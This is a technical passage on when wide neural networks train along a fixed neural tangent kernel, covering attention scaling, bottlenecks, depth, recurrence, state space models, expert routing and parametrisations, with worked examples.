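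Yang divides attention scores by $n$ because every scalar in a Tensor Program must converge to a fixed number. The score $q_i\cdot k_j/n$ does, since it is an average over coordinates. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead gives $\sqrt n$ times that average, and a program can't use $\sqrt n$ as a scalar because it grows without bound. Yang acknowledged in 2019 that his scaling differs from practice, and noted that under square-root scaling a score becomes roughly Gaussian if the products $q_{i\alpha}k_{j\alpha}$ of matching coordinates average to zero, and grows without bound otherwise.

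### What the kernel loses

Attention scores that are averages over the width stay at their initial limits throughout training, as do the averages inside a normalisation layer. The attention weights are functions of these scores, so they stay constant too.

When the scores are divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, the query and key matrices' contributions to the kernel also vanish as $n$ grows. The derivative of the network's output with respect to a score is of order 1 under either scaling. The derivative of a score with respect to a query coordinate is the matching key coordinate divided by $\sqrt n$ or by $n$, so dividing by $n$ shrinks the query weights' gradients by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The kernel multiplies two gradients, so the query matrix's contribution falls from order 1 to order $1/n$, as does the key matrix's.

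The transformer in Theorem 5.3 can still learn through its value matrices, output matrices and feedforward layers, but it cannot learn which tokens to attend to, which is much of what attention is used for in practice.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of heads that each grow with the network, because every head adds instructions to the program. GPT-3 is wide largely because it has many heads of modest size. At a fixed head dimension of 128, the two scalings differ by a constant factor of about 11, and neither makes the scores vanish.

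### Tied queries and keys

The scores don't vanish if queries and keys are related. In 2020, Yang derived the kernel of an example transformer that uses a single vector $k_i=Ux_i$ as query, key and value. The score of a token with itself is then the mean square of $k_i$, which stays positive as the network widens. With four uncorrelated tokens whose vectors have mean square 1, each token's attention weight is 0.475 on itself and 0.175 on each of the others. Hron and colleagues suggested a similar remedy, starting the query and key matrices at the same values.

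This makes the weights depend on the input, but they still don't change during training. The gradient that reaches $k_i$ through its roles as query and key contains averages of a backpropagated gradient times a forward vector. These averages tend to zero because the readout weights have mean zero. The matrix $U$ therefore contributes to the kernel only through $k_i$'s role as value and through the skip connection. Yang's simulations of the transformer kernel used this tied design, so they don't test the kernel of an ordinary transformer.

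If the query and key weights are tied, square-root scaling would make a token's score with itself about $\sqrt n$, which is 8 at $n=64$ and 64 at $n=4{,}096$. In a wide network, each token would then attend almost entirely to itself.

### Random scores under the usual scaling

With independent query and key matrices and square-root scaling, the scores stay random at infinite width. Sakai and colleagues extended the Tensor Programs method to find the exact limit for one untrained attention layer with a fixed number of heads. They proved that the scores become jointly normal with mean zero, independent of the values and across heads. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the limit of $x_i\cdot x_j/n$, which measures how similar the vectors of tokens $i$ and $j$ are. If the entries of the query and key matrices have variance $1/n$, the covariance between the scores $c_{ij}$ and $c_{kl}$ within a head tends to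 $\rho_{ik}\,\rho_{jl}$.

Given the scores, the layer's output is normal. But its variance depends on the scores, so the overall distribution is a mixture of normal distributions and has heavier tails than any single one. Take one head and four uncorrelated tokens, with weights scaled so that each value contributes variance 1. The variance of an output coordinate is then the sum of the squared attention weights:

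| Scores | Variance of the output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0, $-1$ | 0.37 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.76 |

Extra width can't average this randomness away, because all $n$ coordinates of the output share the same few scores. An average over coordinates converges to a fixed number in the ordinary Master Theorem, but in Sakai and colleagues' version it converges in distribution to an expected value that depends on the random scores.

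They checked the prediction by simulating a layer with two heads and four tokens at widths from 16 to 1,024, with 50,000 samples per estimate. The gap between the simulated and predicted distributions shrank steadily as the width grew. The prediction also held at width 256 with either 1 or 256 heads. It still held when they fixed the head dimension at 64 and widened the layer by adding heads, although the proof assumes full $n\times n$ matrices.

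The theorem doesn't apply when queries and keys are tied, and it doesn't cover training or multiple attention layers. Sakai and colleagues describe both extensions as difficult.

### One training step with one head

A small example suggests that the difficulty is more than technical. The numbers are a hand calculation, not a published result.

Take a sequence of two uncorrelated tokens with mean square 1, one head, and a network that reads only the attention output at token 1. Let $a$ be the attention weight that token 1 gives itself, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the outputs that the readout would give for each value alone. Then

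$$f=a\,u_1+(1-a)\,u_2.$$

Under square-root scaling, each score is an inner product of two wide vectors divided by $\sqrt n$, as are $u_1$ and $u_2$. That is the form of the linear network from the section on unlimited training, whose output moves by order 1 in each step. So the scores also move by order 1, even though each individual weight barely changes. Working out the gradients gives the kernel between this sequence and itself:

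$$K=2\big[a^2+(1-a)^2\big]+4a^2(1-a)^2(u_1-u_2)^2.$$

The term in square brackets comes from the values and the readout, and the rest comes from the queries and keys. Suppose both scores start at 0, with $u_1=1$ and $u_2=-1$, so the output starts at 0. The table shows one SGD step at infinite width with the squared loss, a label of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5:

| | Divide by $\sqrt n$ | Divide by $n$ |
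|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a$ | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Output | 0 → 0.96 | 0 → 0.50 |
| Kernel share of values and readout | 1.00 → 1.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Kernel share of queries and keys | 1.00 → 0.62 | 0 → 0 |
| Total kernel | 2.00 → 1.83 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

When the scores are divided by $n$, the step agrees exactly with kernel gradient descent. Under square-root scaling, the initial kernel predicts an output of 1.00, but the actual output is 0.96, and the step changes the kernel by about 8%. The initial kernel is also random. It would have been 1 instead of 2 if $u_1$ and $u_2$ had been equal. So both NTKInit and NTKTrain fail for this network under square-root scaling.

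### Letting the number of heads grow

Using many attention heads can provide the averaging that increasing width cannot. Suppose the network sums $H$ independent heads and divides by $\sqrt H$. The gradient at each score is then smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$, so the scores move less, and the kernel becomes an average over heads. Hidden units in a one-hidden-layer network behave the same way. If 96 heads all started like the one above, the same step would move each attention weight from 0.50 to only about 0.53.

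Hron and colleagues proved the corresponding result for untrained networks. They kept the square-root scaling and sent the number of heads, the head dimension and the layer widths to infinity together. In this limit, the attention output tends to a Gaussian process if the activation function grows no faster than linearly, a condition ReLU meets. In their simulations at a head dimension of 1,000, the output was visibly non-Gaussian with a single head and close to Gaussian with 100 heads.

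If $\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')$ is the covariance between position $i$ of one input and position $j$ of another before the layer, the covariance afterwards is

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')\;\mathbb E\big[a_{ai}(x)\,a_{bj}(x')\big],$$

where the expectation is over the random scores of one head. Dividing by $n$ would replace the expectation with a product of two fixed weights, and this limits what the layer can do. Hron and colleagues proved that no choice of fixed weights reproduces the kernel of a convolution for every possible input covariance, whereas some distribution of random weights does. For example, each head could pick one neighbouring position at random and attend only to that neighbour. Averaging over heads would then give the convolutional kernel.

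The expectation has no closed form for the softmax, so the explicit NTK for the usual square-root scaling is for a network that replaces the softmax with the identity function and uses the raw scores as weights. This NTK contains $4\kappa$, with one $\kappa$ each for the query, key, value and output matrices. When the scores are divided by $n$ instead, the NTK contains only $2\kappa$, because the query and key matrices contribute nothing.

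The theorem about many heads describes the function the network computes at initialization, not how it trains. Hron and colleagues also derived the NTK, but Yang and Littwin consider that derivation informal, as they do those for convolutional and recurrent networks.

Hron and colleagues tested the kernels directly as classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 images, all of the kernels below except those for IMDb came from convolutional networks with a different final stage:

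| Dataset | Kernel | NTK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Global average pooling | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local average pooling | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attention with positional information | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual attention | 80.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | Average pooling and fully connected layers | 85.8% |
| IMDb film reviews | Attention with positional information | 86.1% |

The gains from attention are small, and neither attention kernel on CIFAR-10 relies on random scores. The kernel with positional information divides the scores by the head dimension, and the residual kernel uses fixed weights based on the distance between pixels. The best trained systems at the time reached 97.4% on IMDb. These experiments compare kernels with one another, so they don't test whether a trained transformer follows its kernel.

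### Results on training

The most direct progress on training is for shallow transformers. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) studies gradient descent in the regime where the network stays close to its linearised version. As the number of independent heads grows, the empirical kernel converges to a deterministic limit, and the attention weights still contribute to that limit. An earlier analysis used a scaling that removed attention features in the limit, so this contribution vanished.

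*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives upper bounds on the error of multi-layer self-attention, but explicitly limits them to a lazy regime. It also cites evidence that NTK predictions can be wrong about how quickly real networks improve with scale.

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) uses a mean-field description instead of the fixed-kernel limit. This description tracks the distribution of the parameters as training moves them away from their starting values. The convergence analysis still uses the NTK of attention, and the paper gives conditions under which this kernel is injective, a property similar to full rank.

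Even where a kernel limit exists, networks of practical width may be far from it. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues that a simplified form of attention would need to be impractically wide to reach the kernel regime.

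## Which networks fall outside it?

Some wide networks provably train with a changing kernel. For others, the kernel may well stay fixed, but the existing proofs don't apply. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) gives a criterion that helps tell these cases apart and doesn't depend on Tensor Programs. It compares the size of a network's second derivatives with that of its first derivatives.

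### The Hessian criterion

The Hessian of a network, the matrix of second derivatives of its output with respect to every pair of parameters, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a unit vector, is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere within distance $R$ of the starting weights. Then the gradient changes by at most $\varepsilon R$ in that region, and the kernel, an inner product of two gradients, changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon R$.

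Liu and colleagues point out that a model has exactly the same kernel at all parameter values only if it is linear in its parameters, which means its Hessian is zero.

The one-hidden-layer network shows why the Hessian shrinks with width. Freeze the readout weights $v_i$ at 1 or $-1$ and train only the hidden weights. No term of the output involves two different hidden units, so the Hessian consists of a separate block for each unit:

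$$\frac{v_i\,\phi''(u_i\cdot x)}{\sqrt n}\;x\,x^\top.$$

The norm of such a matrix is the largest norm among its blocks, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the length of the gradient stays of order 1.

In a network with 10,000 hidden units and the sine activation, given an input of length 1, the Hessian's norm is at most 0.01 and the gradient has length 0.75. If the weights move a distance of 2, the kernel between the input and itself, which starts at 0.568, changes by at most about 0.03.

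Liu and colleagues showed that deeper networks follow the same pattern. The derivatives of the output with respect to a layer's $n$ activations are each about $1/\sqrt n$, so the vector they form has length of order 1. The Hessian depends on the vector's largest entry, while the gradient depends on its length. For fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a linear readout, and for mixtures of them, the Hessian's norm is of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This holds with high probability within any fixed distance of the starting weights.

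The theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and it covers fewer architectures than Theorem 5.3. But because it describes the network rather than a particular training run, it applies to any loss and any optimiser that keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their initial values.

The kernel stays fixed because the network is nearly linear over the whole distance the weight vector travels during training. Many papers instead attribute the fixed kernel to the weights barely moving, but Liu and colleagues object that this is true only of individual weights. If the gradient has length at most 0.75, the weight vector must travel at least 1.33 to remove an error of 1, however many weights there are.

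### A non-linear output

If we apply a non-linear function $\psi$ to the output of a wide network $f$, the chain rule gives the gradient of $\psi(f)$ as the gradient of $f$ times the slope $\psi'(f)$. The kernel of $\psi(f)$ between an input and itself is therefore the kernel of $f$ times the squared slope at the current output. Training changes $f$ by order 1, so the slope also changes by order 1.

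If $\psi$ is the hyperbolic tangent and the underlying kernel is 1, the values are:

| Output before tanh | Output after tanh | Kernel after tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

Width doesn't appear in this calculation, so widening the network can't keep the kernel fixed. The Hessian of $\psi(f)$ contains the term $\psi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, whose norm is $|\psi''(f)|$ times the underlying kernel. For tanh at an output of 1, $|\psi''(f)|$ is about 0.64 at any large width. This failure is proved, and it also counts against the explanation that the kernel stays fixed because the weights change little, since adding the tanh makes the kernel change even if every weight takes the same path.

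Training can still succeed when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues proved that if the magnitude of the slope of $\psi$ is always at least some positive constant, gradient descent with small steps brings the squared loss of a wide enough network to zero exponentially fast. Tanh doesn't meet this condition because its slope approaches zero for large inputs.

An experiment tested the effect on 60 one-dimensional inputs in three classes, using networks with one hidden layer of 30 to 1,000,000 ReLU units. With a linear output, the largest relative change in the kernel during training shrank as the width grew. With a softmax or swish (a smooth function similar to ReLU) at the output, the change stayed large at every width tested.

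### Where does the softmax belong?

These results do not necessarily rule out the fixed kernel for classification in general, even though almost every classifier ends in a softmax. Liu and colleagues used a single training run for both the linear-output and softmax networks, so the two had the same weights at every step and differed only in where the kernel was measured. The kernel was nearly constant when measured before the softmax but changed when measured after it.

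Plenk and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the softmax as part of the loss. The network then outputs the logits through a linear readout, and the loss (softmax followed by cross-entropy) has a continuous derivative. Theorem 5.3 therefore covers this network for any fixed number of steps.

The tanh network can be treated in the same way. With the squared loss, the derivative with respect to the output before the tanh is

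$$\chi=(\tanh f-y)\,(1-\tanh^2 f).$$

With a kernel of 1, a label of 1, a learning rate of 1 and a starting output of 0, the first step in the infinite-width limit moves $f$ from 0 to 1 and the second moves it to 1.10. The final output, $\tanh(f)$, therefore goes from 0 to 0.76 to 0.80. Kernel gradient descent on the final output, with its initial kernel, would have reached the label in one step. Kernel gradient descent correctly describes $f$ rather than the final output.

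With a softmax, unlimited training still requires a penalty or smoothed labels to keep the outputs from diverging. Liu and colleagues used neither, but they stopped training once the loss fell below $10^{-4}$. With three classes, the loss reaches that level when the correct class's output exceeds the others by only about 10.

### A narrow layer between wide ones

Moving a non-linear function into the loss works only if no trained layers come after it. Liu and colleagues' other counterexample, a network with a narrow layer in the middle, falls outside Theorem 5.3 because the theorem requires every hidden width to grow.

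In their simplest case, two wide layers with activation $z^2/2$ surround a layer with a single unit. The lower half of the network produces one number $s$, and the upper half turns it into

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\frac{(b_js)^2}{2}=\frac{c\,s^2}{2},\qquad c=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_jb_j^2.$$

The number $s$ is the output of an ordinary wide network with its own fixed kernel. But $f$ is a non-linear function of $s$ with trainable weights, so that function can't be treated as part of the loss. Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the norm of this network's Hessian stays above a positive constant however wide the outer layers are.

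A large Hessian shows that the gradient changes in some direction, though not necessarily the one that training takes. A hand calculation for this network settles the matter. For an input of 1, the infinite-width kernel between the input and itself is $1.75\,(c^2s^2+s^4)$. Suppose $c$ and $s$ both start at 1, the label is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One SGD step on the squared loss then gives:

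| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 1.09 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1.18 |
| Output | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Kernel | 3.50 | 5.31 |

The kernel rises by about half in a single step. It is also random at initialisation, because $c$ and $s$ are random. So both NTKInit and NTKTrain fail.

Liu and colleagues' proof covers only a single-unit bottleneck with these quadratic activations. Their experiments used ReLU activations, with outer layers 10,000 units wide and bottlenecks of 3 to 1,000 units. The change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the bottleneck's width, so the narrowest layer determined how close the kernel was to constant.

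### Depth that grows with width

Theorem 5.3 also fixes the number of layers. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens in fully connected ReLU networks when the depth $d$ and the width $n$ grow together. For the kernel between an input and itself at initialisation, they proved that

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K^2]}{\mathbb E[K]^2}\;\approx\;e^{5d/n}$$

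up to constant factors. This ratio would be 1 for a deterministic kernel. At width 1,000, the exponential is 1.05 for 10 layers, 1.65 for 100 layers and 148 for 1,000 layers. Because of the unspecified constants, these figures show how fast the randomness grows rather than its exact size.

A rough calculation shows where the 5 comes from. With the usual weight variance for ReLU, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an average of $n$ terms of the form $2\max(0,z)^2$, where $z$ is standard normal. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has mean 1, variance $5/n$ and mean square $1+5/n$. Over $d$ layers the mean squares multiply to $(1+5/n)^d$, which is close to $e^{5d/n}$, so the small fluctuations in each layer compound with depth instead of averaging out.

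When layers have different widths, the sum of $1/n_j$ over the layers replaces $d/n$. A single layer of width 3 therefore adds about as much to the exponent as 333 layers of width 1,000, which fits the behaviour of bottlenecks.

The kernel also moves during training. For the squared loss and one SGD step on a single input, Hanin and Nica proved that the average relative change in the kernel, per unit of learning rate, is of order

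$$\frac{d^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5d/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the input dimension. The kernel's average size grows in proportion to $d$, so a learning rate of order $1/d$ is needed to keep the change in the output at a fixed size. This removes one factor of $d$. If the input dimension is fixed and the depth is proportional to the width, the relative change still doesn't vanish. Fixed-kernel training therefore fails in this joint limit, although each network with a fixed number of layers obeys it as its width grows.

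Hanin and Nica note that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless the depth-to-width ratio $d/n$ is fairly small. They conjecture that for some range of small but positive ratios, training is stable and the kernel still adapts to the data.

If the width grows much faster than the depth, the kernel stays deterministic, but *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* explains that the infinite-width predictor loses its ability to distinguish inputs outside the training set as the depth increases. For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, the paper shows that choosing the depth and stopping time to suit the dataset's size can prevent this.

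Hanin and Nica left the case of residual networks open. The instability depends on how strongly each layer acts on the signal, and a common remedy is to multiply each residual branch by $1/\sqrt d$. By a rough calculation, each layer then adds a relative variance of order $1/(dn)$ to the signal's squared length, for a total of order $1/n$ over all $d$ layers. The forward signal could therefore stay nearly deterministic even if the depth is proportional to the width, but this does not prove that the kernel stays fixed. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) studies infinitely deep networks, but its limit is different because it takes the width to infinity first and uses a parametrisation designed for feature learning.

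### Long sequences

Recurrent networks become unreliable sooner, because they reuse one matrix at every step and so repeatedly amplify the same directions. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derived an exact formula for the average squared size of the signal in a linear recurrence with complex Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$. The infinite-width prediction is 1 at every step. At width 10,000, the formula gives:

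| Steps | Average squared size of the signal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1.82 |
| 300 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 177 |

The prediction fails once the number of sequence steps is comparable to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. In a feedforward network, it fails only when the depth is comparable to $n$. By the $\sqrt n$ measure, a sequence of 10,000 items would need a width of around 100 million. With real weights, the signal is at least as large.

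Seleznova's theorem concerns the size of signals at initialisation. The backward signal grows in the same way, and the kernel combines the forward and backward signals, so the kernel probably departs from its limit on a similar scale. This conclusion about the kernel is inferred from the formula and is not part of the theorem.

### Models that factorise a tensor

Failing to be a Tensor Program doesn't imply that the kernel changes. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied a model that approximates a large array of numbers, or tensor, by a sum of $H$ products. An array of order 3, whose entries have three indices from 1 to $p$, has the model

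$$f_{ijk}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{hi}\,b_{hj}\,c_{hk}.$$

The trainable weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$. Both $H$ and $p$ go to infinity, so the input size grows with the model. Yarotsky and colleagues state that for order 3 and above, this model isn't a Tensor Program even at initialisation.

Nevertheless, they found a fixed-kernel limit when each index has its own weights. As $H$ grows, the initial kernel, suitably scaled, converges to a positive constant between an entry and itself and to zero between different entries. If $H$ grows fast enough relative to $p$ and the initial weights have a suitable size, training under gradient flow on the squared loss also follows this fixed kernel. Their target has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each diagonal entry of the output approaches 1 as $1-e^{-\eta t}$. They prove that each coefficient of the output's power series in time converges, which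 is weaker than convergence of the whole training run, and they acknowledge that their framework isn't yet fully rigorous.

The outcome changes when all the indices share the same weights. For order 2, the model is $f_{ij}=\sum_h u_{hi}u_{hj}$. A diagonal entry is a sum of squares, $f_{ii}=\sum_h u_{hi}^2$, and its gradient has entries $2u_{hi}$, so its kernel with itself is exactly $4f_{ii}$. Lowering this entry from 2 to 1 therefore lowers the kernel from 8 to 4, for any $H$. Yarotsky and colleagues proved that the kernel ends at its initial value only if the outputs do too.

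This shared-weight model also violates Yang's condition on the readout, because the same weights appear in both factors. Yarotsky and colleagues found no scaling that corresponds to a fixed kernel for orders 4, 6 and so on, which suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it.

### State space models

Structured state space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are an alternative to transformers for long sequences. They update a hidden state by a linear recurrence whose transition matrix is initialized with chosen values rather than random ones. *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* (Vankadara, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Tensor Programs can't in general represent these models.

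The Master Theorem treats the coordinates of a vector as draws from a single distribution. In one version of S4, however, the transition matrix is diagonal with entries $-\tfrac12+i\pi k$ for $k=1,2,\dots$, and computing the first hidden state involves dividing coordinate $k$ by the $k$th entry, so the tenth coordinate has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. Vankadara and colleagues showed by induction that no Tensor Program can produce such a vector, because the initial vectors have equal variance in every coordinate and every instruction preserves this.

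The proof treats the size of the hidden state as a width that goes to infinity. It shows that Theorem 5.3 doesn't apply, but it doesn't show that the kernel changes. Vankadara and colleagues wanted to know how to scale these models so that they learn features. The researchers suggest that a future version of the theorem could require something weaker than identical distributions.

In practice, the hidden state's size is often much smaller than the number of channels. If that size stays fixed, the unequal variances are no longer an obstacle, since there are only finitely many of them. But Mamba also computes some of its recurrence's coefficients by projecting all the channels down to a vector the size of the state. This projection resembles a bottleneck, which is a heuristic reason to expect the kernel to change during training under ordinary scaling.

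### Routing between experts

A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to the experts with the highest scores. The selection changes abruptly when two scores cross, but the Master Theorem for training requires functions that depend continuously on the program's scalars.

Suppose the router's scores behave like attention scores with independent queries and keys. If the router divides the scores by $n$, they all tend to zero, where the choice of expert is discontinuous, so the selected expert does not converge as the width grows. If it divides them by $\sqrt n$, they are almost surely distinct, but training can change them by order 1.

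The kernel can jump when one expert's routing score overtakes another's. Two inputs that go to different experts share no expert weights, so those weights contribute nothing to the kernel between them. If a training step then routes both inputs to the same expert, that contribution can become positive in a single step, at any width.

A router that takes only the raw input and isn't trained avoids the problem. It routes each input the same way at every width and every training step, so for a fixed set of inputs the rest of the network is an ordinary network with fixed connections. If that network meets the conditions of Theorem 5.3, its training follows a fixed kernel that depends on the router's initial weights.

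## Does it depend on the parametrisation and the optimiser?

It depends on both. A wide network follows a fixed kernel only if its weights and learning rate scale suitably with width, as they do in the NTK parametrisation. Other scalings also have well-defined infinite-width limits, but in these the hidden layers learn features and the kernel changes. Under the NTK parametrisation, training with momentum or Adam still gives a closed equation for the outputs, but the equation no longer describes kernel gradient descent on the current loss derivative.

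### A family of scalings

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, described how a fully connected network scales with its width $n$ by three kinds of exponent:

- The weight matrix of layer $l$ is $n^{-a_l}$ times a matrix of trainable numbers.
- The trainable numbers start as normal variables with variance $n^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ doesn't depend on the width.

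The table gives $a_l$ and $b_l$ for each kind of layer in four parametrisations:

| Parametrisation | First layer | Middle layers | Readout | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a stable learning rate | 0, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, ½ | 1 |
| NTK | 0, 0 | ½, 0 | ½, 0 | 0 |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, 0 | None | 1, 0 | −1 |
| Maximal-update | −½, ½ | 0, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

Some rows look different but describe the same training. Raising every $a_l$ by $\theta$ and lowering every $b_l$ by $\theta$ leaves the initial network unchanged but shrinks its gradients, and lowering $c$ by $2\theta$ exactly offsets this. With $\theta=\tfrac12$, these changes turn the maximal-update parametrisation of a network with one hidden layer into the mean-field one, which researchers had already studied separately.

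The standard parametrisation is the default in common software, except that the default learning rate doesn't shrink with width. Without the NTK factors the kernel grows like $n$, so at width 10,000 a learning rate of 0.1 could change the output by about 1,000 in one step. Yang and Hu proved that the outputs stay bounded only if the learning rate shrinks like $1/n$, and that the network then follows a fixed kernel. (Haas and colleagues' networks, which learned features at larger rates under cross-entropy, did so with outputs that diverge.)

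### Kernel or features, never both

Yang and Hu's main theorem applies to scalings that meet two conditions. The scaling must be stable, meaning that hidden values start at order 1 and that neither they nor the outputs grow with width during training. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that training changes the output in the limit. Every such scaling then belongs to exactly one of two classes:

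- **Kernel regime.** For every choice of data, loss and $\eta$, the outputs follow kernel gradient descent with one fixed kernel.
- **Feature learning.** For at least some choice of these, the coordinates of the last hidden vector move by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows.

During training, the coordinates of the last hidden vector move by order $n^{-r}$, where $n$ is the width, so stability requires $r\ge0$. The network is in the kernel regime if $r>0$ and learns features if $r=0$.

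To find $r$, start with the gradient that reaches the hidden layers. It has the same size as the readout weights, say $n^{-g}$. A step changes the matrix of a middle layer by order $n^{-g-c-2a_l}$ per entry. In the next forward pass, each hidden value adds up $n$ of these changes, and they line up because the new activations resemble the old ones. The hidden values therefore move by order $n^{-r_l}$, with

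$$r_l=g+c+2a_l-1.$$

The first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so the $-1$ drops out there. Let $r$ be the smallest of these exponents. The NTK parametrisation has $g=\tfrac12$, which gives $r=\tfrac12$. The maximal-update parametrisation has $g=1$, and every layer has $r_l=0$. Yang and Hu proved that this is the only stable scaling in which every weight matrix changes as much as it can and the initial readout weights also contribute fully.

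The kernel stays fixed if the hidden values barely move, because the activation function is effectively linear over that range. Once they move by order 1, the curvature of the activation function affects the output. The first step of kernel gradient descent changes the output in exact proportion to the learning rate, which can't hold when large changes in the hidden values pass through a bounded function such as tanh.

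The theorem's proof assumes that the activation is either tanh or a smooth function that can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. Yang and Hu expect the theorem to hold more widely, but some assumption is necessary. In a linear network with one hidden layer, if only the first layer trains, the hidden values can move by order 1 while the kernel stays exactly fixed, because the output is linear in the trained weights. The theorem also fixes the number of steps, so it doesn't conflict with the catapult effect, which takes longer as the width grows, with the number of steps growing as the logarithm of the width.

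The division between kernel and feature-learning scalings is sharp only in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Littwin (2023) describe a continuous range of scalings in which every hidden layer moves by order $n^{-s}$, where $n$ is the width and $s$ runs from 0 (maximal-update) to ½ (NTK). With $s=0.1$ the limit is a fixed kernel, but $n^{-s}$ is still 0.4 at width 10,000 and 0.1 at width 10 billion, so a network of any realistic width could learn features substantially.

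Yang and Hu proved that, in the kernel regime at infinite width, fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a randomly initialised one, because pretraining leaves the hidden layers' random features unchanged. They called this a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of practical networks.

### One hidden layer under both scalings

Take the usual one-hidden-layer network with standard normal weights $u_i$ and $v_i$, and write the maximal-update version in its mean-field form. One SGD step on $x_t$ then gives:

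| | NTK | Maximal-update |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the output sum | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta n$ |
| Initial output | Random, of order 1 | Of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Change in hidden value $h_i(x)$ | $-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\eta\chi_t(x_t\cdot x)\phi'(h_i(x_t))v_i$ | $-\eta\chi_t(x_t\cdot x)\phi'(h_i(x_t))v_i$ |
| Change in $v_i$ | $-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\eta\chi_t\phi(h_i(x_t))$ | $-\eta\chi_t\phi(h_i(x_t))$ |
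| Change in the output | Of order 1 | Of order 1 |

Under maximal-update scaling, each hidden value changes by order 1 and the change is correlated with its readout weight, so the output sum changes by order $n$ and must be multiplied by $1/n$ to stay finite. The terms of the initial output have random signs and add up to only order $\sqrt n$, so after the same scaling the initial output goes to zero as $n$ grows. This is why every feature-learning limit in the family starts at zero and is deterministic, whereas the NTK limit starts from a random function.

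The Master Theorem gives the maximal-update limit too. For a one-dimensional input, let $U_0$ and $V_0$ be independent standard normal variables that represent the weights of one random hidden unit. If $\phi'$ is pseudo-Lipschitz, the limit is

$$V_{t+1}=V_t-\eta\mathring\chi_t\,\phi(x_tU_t),\qquad U_{t+1}=U_t-\eta\mathring\chi_t\,x_tV_t\,\phi'(x_tU_t),\qquad \mathring f_t(x)=\mathbb E[V_t\,\phi(xU_t)].$$

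The current outputs no longer determine the next ones, so the calculation has to follow the joint distribution of $U_t$ and $V_t$, which becomes more complicated at every training step. Yang and Hu note that even for polynomial activations, the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The sine network shows the difference after a single step. Take an input of 1, a label of 1 and the squared loss, with an output of 0 at the start. The initial kernel value is exactly 1, so the NTK limit raises the output to $\eta$. Working out the expectation above for the maximal-update limit gives

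$$\mathring f_1=\eta\;\mathbb E\big[e^{-\eta^2\cos^2(U_0)/2}\big].$$

| $\eta$ | Output in the NTK limit | Output in the maximal-update limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.82 |

The two limits agree for small steps and differ more as the hidden values move further. But small steps don't keep the kernel fixed over a whole training run. In the one-input linear network, the kernel was $2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}$ under the NTK parametrisation, and the same calculation with maximal-update scaling gives $2\sqrt{1+f^2}$. Under gradient flow to a label of 1, the maximal-update kernel therefore rises from 2 to 2.83 at any width.

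### Early experiments

Yang and Hu compared the limits on two tasks that depend on learned features. They used linear networks with one hidden layer to keep the exact calculation tractable.

The first task was Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The test asks for analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". These are the percentages of correct answers after training on two extracts from Wikipedia:

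| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Maximal-update limit | NTK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.2 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 0.0 |

The zeros are expected in theory, because word vectors stay random in the NTK limit and each answer is therefore a random guess from a vocabulary of 71,291 or 142,276 words. The finite networks are a more informative comparison because they approach the feature-learning limit as they get wider.

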